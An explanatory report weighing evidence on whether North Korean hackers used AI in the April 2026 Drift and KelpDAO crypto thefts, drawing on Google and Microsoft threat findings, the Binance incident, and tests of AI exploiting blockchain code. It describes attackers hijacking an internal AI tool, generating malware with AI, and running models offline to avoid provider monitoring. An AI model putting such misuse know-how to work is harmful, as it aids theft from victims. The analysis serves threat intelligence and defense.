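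**Designing the exploits.** Carlsen suspected in May that AI had helped to "engineer" both thefts. At Drift, the attackers needed to create a token, give it a false price history and prepare a set of transactions, all of which an experienced Solana programmer could do. The KelpDAO attack required more specialized software, which gave false data to the verifier while deceiving the monitoring tools. The attackers built part of it with a freely available programming library, and a skilled programmer could do everything LayerZero describes.

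The attackers may well have used an AI coding assistant, since many ordinary programmers did by 2026. That is a guess based on common practice, not on anything investigators found in these cases. The claim that AI came up with either plan is much stronger, and no published evidence supports it.

The idea that AI coordinated the thefts is unsupported, and neither TRM nor either victim appears to have claimed it. Drift's attackers had days between most of their preparatory steps, which is enough time for people to manage them. At KelpDAO, 65 minutes passed between the start of the traffic flood and the release of the money, and the attackers could have planned that sequence beforehand or run it from a simple script. According to SBS, Microsoft found that people in North Korea's hacking groups still make the final decisions.

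AI probably made little difference to the laundering. TRM has reported no use of AI in laundering the proceeds of either theft, and ordinary programs can explain the speed and the repeated transfers. The KelpDAO thieves used stolen tokens as collateral for loans on Aave. Borrowing against a token is a common way to raise money without selling it, and anyone familiar with DeFi would know that Aave offers such loans, although Bloomberg described the approach as novel.

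### What direct evidence would look like

The best evidence would probably come from an AI provider. If a company such as OpenAI or Anthropic found an account whose user had asked about Drift's Security Council and durable nonces in early March, the content and timing would be hard to explain innocently. Investigators would still have to connect the account to the thieves, for example through a payment, an email address or code that later appeared in the attack. An IP address alone might not be enough, because LayerZero's attackers connected through commercial services that hide a user's location. Providers sometimes publish such findings. Bloomberg noted that Anthropic disclosed in November 2025 that attackers had used Claude to try to break into about 30 organizations.

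Even a thorough search by every major AI company could not rule out AI use, because someone who runs a model on their own computer leaves no record with a provider. The Block's *North Korea's Kimsuky integrates AI into cyberattacks targeting crypto and finance* (2026) reports that, according to the security company Genians, a different North Korean group runs language models offline.

In that case, the evidence would have to come from the attackers' equipment. Police who seized a server might find saved prompts, a model's answers or drafts of the messages the attackers sent to their victims. These would be most convincing if they dated from before the thefts and contained details the public did not yet know, because after April anyone could have asked a chatbot how the Drift attack worked.

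Malware can also contain evidence of AI use, such as an instruction to contact a language model, the text of a prompt or an API key for a model provider. This would show that the attackers used AI during the break-in, but not that AI had planned it. Code that looks as if a chatbot wrote it would be weaker evidence, because programmers reuse other people's code and may not know whether a chatbot wrote it.

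The people who met Drift's staff might be the easiest source to reach. If police questioned them, they could say who prepared their false histories and technical answers, although they might not know whether that person used AI. Any messages they kept from whoever recruited them could also replace some of the deleted Telegram chats.

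## Do other cases and tests make AI use more likely?

Other cases make it more likely that the April thieves used AI, but mainly for research, programming and writing messages. In 2025 Google caught the group that TRM Labs blames for the KelpDAO theft using Gemini for such work, and Microsoft later found the same group using AI throughout its operations. There appear to be no similar public findings about the groups that Drift and Mandiant named. Tests also show that AI can find and exploit flaws in the code of blockchain programs, but the April thieves did not rely on such flaws.

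### What Google found in Gemini's records

AI providers can read what hackers typed into their models, so their reports are better evidence of AI use than a victim's impressions. NK News reported that by January 2025 Google had seen at least nine North Korean groups using Gemini, including to research targets and develop malicious code.

In November 2025, Google's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* reported that UNC4899 (TraderTraitor) had used Gemini to develop code, research exploits and improve its tools. This is the finding closest to the April thefts, and Google published it more than five months before the KelpDAO theft.

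Google covered the group in three sentences and did not publish the prompts, say how many accounts were involved or report whether any of the code worked. It thought the group was probably preparing to attack web browsers and edge devices, which are machines such as routers that connect a private network to the internet. LayerZero's account of the KelpDAO attack instead describes a deceived developer and altered servers.

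Google disabled the accounts, so the hackers could not have used them in 2026, but they could have opened new ones or switched to another company's model. The finding shows that TraderTraitor was already using a language model for hacking before it turned to LayerZero. Because the group had tried AI for programming in 2025, it is unlikely to have avoided it entirely the following spring.

Google also described UNC1069, another North Korean group that steals cryptocurrency. The group used Gemini to find out where wallet programs store their data and to write work excuses and requests in Spanish to reschedule meetings. It also tried to get code for stealing cryptocurrency, and Google disabled its account. Separately, Google saw the group use deepfake images and video of people in the crypto industry to trick targets into installing malicious software.

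In February 2026 Google reported that a third group, UNC2970, had used Gemini to profile valuable targets. According to The Hacker News (2026), the group looked up major cybersecurity and defense companies, their technical jobs and what those jobs paid. The April attackers similarly had to find out who could approve changes at Drift and which LayerZero developer helped maintain the RPC nodes. UNC2970's use of Gemini supports TRM's original idea that North Korean hackers use AI for reconnaissance, although the group was researching a different industry.

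Google's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026), published on May 11, described heavier AI use. A North Korean group called APT45 had sent thousands of repetitive prompts to analyze known software flaws and check whether sample exploits worked. Google thought this would be impractical without AI. Google also reported the first case in which it believed hackers had used AI to develop an exploit for a previously unknown flaw. TRM Labs mentioned that exploit in August when discussing North Korean methods, but Google had attributed it to criminals, not North Korea.

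Google owns Mandiant, which investigated both April thefts, so Google may have evidence from the victims' computers as well as Gemini's records. Google does not appear to have publicly connected Gemini with either theft. This is slight evidence that the thieves did not use Gemini heavily, though Mandiant may not be free to share what it learns from clients. Google's silence has no bearing on whether the thieves used ChatGPT, Claude or a model on their own computers.

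### How Microsoft's view changed

*AI as Tradecraft* (2026), an episode of The Microsoft Threat Intelligence Podcast, interviews two Microsoft analysts who study North Korean hackers. Microsoft released it on March 11, the day the Drift attackers' 10 ether left Tornado Cash. One of the analysts, Greg Schlomer, said the earliest adopters of AI were North Korea's fake IT workers and Coral Sleet, a group that hacks for money. Asked whether the hackers used AI to look for new software flaws, he said he did not know that Microsoft had seen that specifically.

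Schlomer, a Microsoft specialist, contrasted these early adopters with the two main suspects, Citrine Sleet (UNC4736) and Jade Sleet (TraderTraitor). He described the two as more bureaucratic organizations that probably could not just start experimenting, so he expected them to be slow to adopt AI. Both operations were under way when he said this.

Schlomer's view of the two groups was partly a guess based on how they are organized, and for TraderTraitor it fits poorly with what Google reported in November. He also said the change was only beginning and that he might answer differently in six months.

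Microsoft reached a different view of Jade Sleet. On October 29, Microsoft's *Tracking AI adoption in North Korean threat actor tradecraft* (2026) ranked eight groups and put Jade Sleet and two others at the highest of four stages. According to IntelFusions' *North Korea's hackers have woven AI into daily operations* (2026), that stage means a group uses AI across its whole workflow. Between June 8 and 12, Jade Sleet's hackers posed as recruiters for a fake company that supposedly used AI to analyze blockchains, then did the same with two more fake companies. Microsoft took the speed and breadth of this work as a sign of generative AI. It also thought AI coding tools such as Cursor had probably helped the group produce malware, according to OKDIARIO's *Microsoft destapa cómo usan la IA los hackers de Corea del Norte*.

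The recruiting campaign came about two months after the KelpDAO theft, and Jade Sleet may have adopted AI more fully in between. Microsoft inferred AI use from results, much as TRM investigator Nick Carlsen did for the April thefts. A few people could set up three fake companies in five days without AI, especially if they had prepared the websites beforehand. But Microsoft's inference is more modest than Carlsen's, because language models clearly write profiles and recruiting messages well.

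Infobae's *Ocho grupos de hackers de Corea del Norte usan IA para atacar* (2026) lists all eight groups, and Citrine Sleet is not among them. Microsoft ranked the most active groups, so it may have left Citrine Sleet out because the group was not active enough or because Microsoft had too little evidence. Either way, the ranking is not evidence that Citrine Sleet, the group Drift named, used AI.

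A low rank, or no rank, is weak evidence that a group avoids AI. Microsoft ranked Emerald Sleet, also called Kimsuky, lowest of the eight. Yet Genians found Kimsuky running language models offline, where outside companies have little chance of seeing them. A group that hides its AI use well could rank below one that uses AI less.

AI could also make it harder to tell who carried out a theft. The second analyst on Microsoft's podcast, introduced as Vlad H, said that hackers were already using malware written entirely by AI. He recalled a colleague who could name a malicious program's author from how its code was arranged. He expected that skill to become useless because a different prompt produces code in a different style. If the April thieves used AI to write their malware, investigators would have had fewer clues about which North Korean group it came from.

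### Fake employees and careless thieves

The most extensive evidence of North Korean AI use concerns the country's fake IT workers, whose operation Microsoft calls Jasper Sleet. They use AI to write résumés and interview answers and to keep the details of several invented workers consistent. Schlomer pointed out that honest applicants ask chatbots for the same help, so the fake workers don't need to get around a model's safeguards.

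The number of these applicants seems to be growing quickly. In *How North Korea perfected the crypto heist* (Sabin, 2026), the head of the security company Pindrop said that North Koreans submitted one in 343 job applications across its customers in 2025 and one in 47 in 2026, about a sevenfold rise that he attributed to cheap AI tools. However, Pindrop's customers may not be typical employers, and the count depends on the company's own judgement of who is North Korean.

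Jasper Sleet has thousands of North Korean IT workers in loosely connected cells, while TraderTraitor may have about a dozen members. The IT workers' habits are therefore weak evidence of how TraderTraitor works. Those habits are more relevant to one part of the Drift theft, because the people posing as traders also needed believable work histories and online profiles, which the IT workers were using AI to produce on a large scale.

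Better evidence of AI use in hacking comes from HexagonalRodent, a group that the security company Expel described in April and attributed to North Korea. According to Infobae, the hackers offered programmers fake jobs and sent them an infected technical test. Expel found that they had used ChatGPT and Cursor, and they had left the prompts they wrote to generate their code where investigators could read them. Investigators have published nothing of this kind about the April thefts.

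Between January and March 2026, the group obtained data from 26,584 wallets on 2,726 computers. Those wallets held up to $12 million. Expel could not confirm that the hackers had taken it all, since physical security keys may have protected some wallets, but CybersecAsia's *North Korean hackers steal more than US$12m from Web3 developers using AI* (2026) treats the $12 million as the amount stolen.

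HexagonalRodent used AI to prepare an attack that resembles the first step of the attack on LayerZero, where a developer may also have received an infected job test. The two operations overlapped in March. But Marcus Hutchins, who wrote Expel's report, told Wired that AI lets North Korea's less skilled workers run successful campaigns. TraderTraitor includes some of the country's most experienced hackers, who needed such help less, though they may have used it anyway to save time. Google compares AI used by skilled hackers to the ready-made attack toolkits that professionals already use.

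The April theft from Zerion is closer in method to the LayerZero attack. Zerion believed the hackers had used AI to deceive its staff. AMBCrypto reports that they gained access to logged-in sessions, credentials, and the private keys to wallets Zerion used for testing and internal purposes. The LayerZero attackers also deceived an employee and then took over logged-in sessions.

The Security Alliance (SEAL) investigated similar attacks between February 6 and April 7 and linked 164 malicious websites to UNC1069. That makes UNC1069 a plausible suspect in the Zerion theft, especially since Google had already caught it using deepfakes, but investigators blame other groups for the Drift and KelpDAO hacks. Zerion lost less than a two-thousandth of what Drift did. AI can help hackers deceive an employee, but what they can then steal depends on that employee's access.

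The table sets out these cases.

| Group | When | What it used AI for | Evidence | Reported result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UNC4899 (TraderTraitor) | By November 2025 | Code, exploit research, tools | Gemini accounts, seen by Google | Google disabled the accounts |
| UNC1069 | By November 2025 | Research, messages, attempted theft code | Gemini account, seen by Google | Google disabled the account |
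| UNC2970 | By February 2026 | Profiling targets | Gemini use, seen by Google | None |
| HexagonalRodent | January to March 2026 | Writing malware | Exposed prompts, found by Expel | Data from wallets holding up to $12 million |
| Zerion's attackers | April 2026 | Messages, images and video | The victim's judgement | About $100,000 stolen |
| APT45 | By May 2026 | Analyzing known flaws, checking exploits | Prompts, seen by Google | A larger stock of exploits |
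| Jade Sleet (TraderTraitor) | June 2026 | Fake recruiters | Speed of the work, judged by Microsoft | None |
| Jasper Sleet (IT workers) | Continuing in 2026 | Résumés, interviews, invented identities | Microsoft's monitoring | Remote jobs |

### The AI tool in the Binance theft

The use of AI in the Binance theft of October 29 was unusual because the AI belonged to Binance. Binance said in its November 3 incident report that attackers had infected one employee's computer through a fake recruitment process. On October 20, they used that computer and one of Binance's internal AI tools to take control of two other engineers' devices, according to The Block's *Binance says hackers used fake job interview, internal AI tool* (2026).

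A hijacked company tool does not show that the attackers had their own AI or used any to plan the theft. Ori Segal, a security executive interviewed in The Jerusalem Post's *Binance hack exposed risk from its own AI tools, expert says*, thought the tool was the only new element and the other steps needed no AI. Experts quoted the day after the theft in The National's *Binance hack shows AI could make crypto attacks 'more dangerous', analysts warn* (2026) had seen no sign of AI, but they spoke before Binance described its tool.

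The speed of the theft is not a sign of AI either. Eric Jardine of Chainalysis told Axios that the transactions came too fast for a person to have approved each one, so a computer must have done it. But an ordinary program could have done this, just as one could have made Drift's ten-second withdrawals.

### Could AI have carried out a crypto theft by itself?

Unlike reports about hackers, tests of AI systems show what was possible. In December 2025 Anthropic published a study of that year's attacks on blockchain programs. Bloomberg reports that the study concluded AI could have carried out more than half of them on its own, although the real attackers were presumably skilled people. Anthropic's researchers wrote that "profitable autonomous exploitation can happen today".

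They also found that "potential exploit revenue", the money such attacks could bring in, had been doubling every 1.3 months, while the cost of an attack had fallen sharply. At that rate, revenue after t months grows by a factor of:

growth = 2^(t ÷ 1.3)

That growth would be about eightfold over the four months from December to April, and roughly 600-fold over a year. Growth that fast cannot last long, because blockchain programs hold a limited amount of money. A few valuable targets can also change the total a great deal. By the same trend, AI available in October 2025, when the Drift attackers were already approaching contributors, could have taken only about a third as much as AI available in December.

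Anthropic's result may make theft look easier than it is. Every attack it counted had already succeeded, so each program was known to have an exploitable flaw. A thief has to choose targets without knowing that, and many will have no useful flaw. The result still matters because a thief with cheap AI could afford to examine many programs and fail on most of them.

In another test, Daejun Park and Matt Gleason, engineers at the crypto investment firm a16z, used an AI that had learned from past DeFi hacks. They wrote on April 28, 2026 that it always found the flaw in a given service but could not fully design a profitable exploit. Designing the exploit can be much harder than finding the flaw. For instance, an attacker may notice that a service relies on a price that traders can push up, but still have to arrange loans and trades so that the stolen money exceeds their cost.

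The two results do not necessarily conflict, since the teams used different tests. Together they make it reasonable to think that in spring 2026 AI could find many flaws in public code and exploit some of them without help.

### Did the thieves have Mythos?

Park and Gleason ran their test before Anthropic unveiled Mythos and planned to repeat it with that model if they got access. In April, Anthropic had given Mythos Preview only to selected organizations. It declined to tell Bloomberg whether it had repeated its own study with the model.

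Bloomberg found no evidence that the April hackers had access to Mythos, and the timing also makes Mythos an unlikely explanation. The Drift attackers had the signatures they needed by March 30. The KelpDAO attackers were still exploring LayerZero's systems in mid-April, so a leaked copy of Mythos or a stolen account could in theory have helped them near the end. Nobody has reported either.

Neither test shows what AI can do now. Epoch AI's June review of the public evidence, *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?*, found that Mythos was about seven months ahead of the trend in exploiting software flaws, though its practical advantage in finding them was unclear. The a16z agent had failed at exploitation, so a stronger model might well have passed that test. On June 9 Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5, a model in the same class as Mythos, for general use, with safeguards that sent some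 requests to a weaker model. Hackers planning a theft in late 2026 could therefore have had much better tools than the April thieves did.

### Why tests on contract code don't fit the April thefts

Anthropic and a16z tested attacks on the programs that hold money on a blockchain. Neither April theft exploited a flaw in such a program, so even an AI that read the code perfectly would not have found the way in. A realistic test of the Drift attack would have to include months of winning strangers' trust.

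Google's example of criminals using AI is closer to what happened at KelpDAO. The criminals had planned to bypass two-factor authentication in a popular administration tool. The flaw was an exception the developer had built in that trusted something it should not have, rather than an ordinary programming mistake. Google thinks language models are especially good at noticing such contradictions. KelpDAO's reliance on one verifier was also misplaced trust, so the attackers could plausibly have used a model to find it, though the setting was public anyway.

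Once inside LayerZero, the attackers had to deal with its access controls. Google wrote in May that even the best models struggled with the complicated permission rules of large organizations. But hackers had already used AI for parts of this work. Google's November report described suspected Chinese hackers who asked Gemini how to use temporary credentials they had for a cloud service. The KelpDAO attackers, who had stolen session keys, could have asked a model for similar help.

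By September, Google had seen attackers use AI more extensively. *Google warns of AI-powered cyberattacks in live ops* (Mitchell, 2026) describes hackers who had broken into a cloud system and used an AI coding tool to plan, build and run a campaign that collected large numbers of passwords and other credentials. The campaign took less than six hours and needed little human input. Mitchell's summary does not link the case to North Korea.

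### How much should this change the odds?

What matters most for KelpDAO is how routinely TraderTraitor was using AI by the spring of 2026. Suppose, with invented numbers, that someone starts with a 40% chance that AI was a routine tool for the group. If it was, assume a 90% chance that the hackers used it for research or programming in the KelpDAO theft, and if it was not, a 30% chance. The overall probability is:

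(0.40 × 0.90) + (0.60 × 0.30) = 54%

If Google's and Microsoft's findings raise the chance of routine use to 70%, the result is:

(0.70 × 0.90) + (0.30 × 0.30) = 72%

The same findings raise the probability that AI came up with the plan by much less. If that probability is 10% when AI is a routine tool and 3% when it is not, the overall probability rises only from about 6% to 8%. Hackers who use a chatbot every day to correct their code may still choose the target and work out the attack themselves. Microsoft (2026) wrote in March that people still decided the objectives and targets even where AI did some of the work.

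The case for AI use in the Drift hack is weaker, because the findings about TraderTraitor concern a different group. There is still general evidence that North Koreans use AI to research people, write messages and build false identities. The Drift attackers did all three, and they worked for six months during a period when many North Korean hackers had access to chatbots. It would be unsurprising if they had used one for some of the writing, but nothing in these cases suggests that they used AI for more than that.

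The tests mainly counter the objection that AI was not good enough. A model that can write a working attack on a blockchain program could probably also have written code to create Drift's false token or send the withdrawals. The tests make it more plausible that AI helped with the programming, but they don't show that either group needed it.
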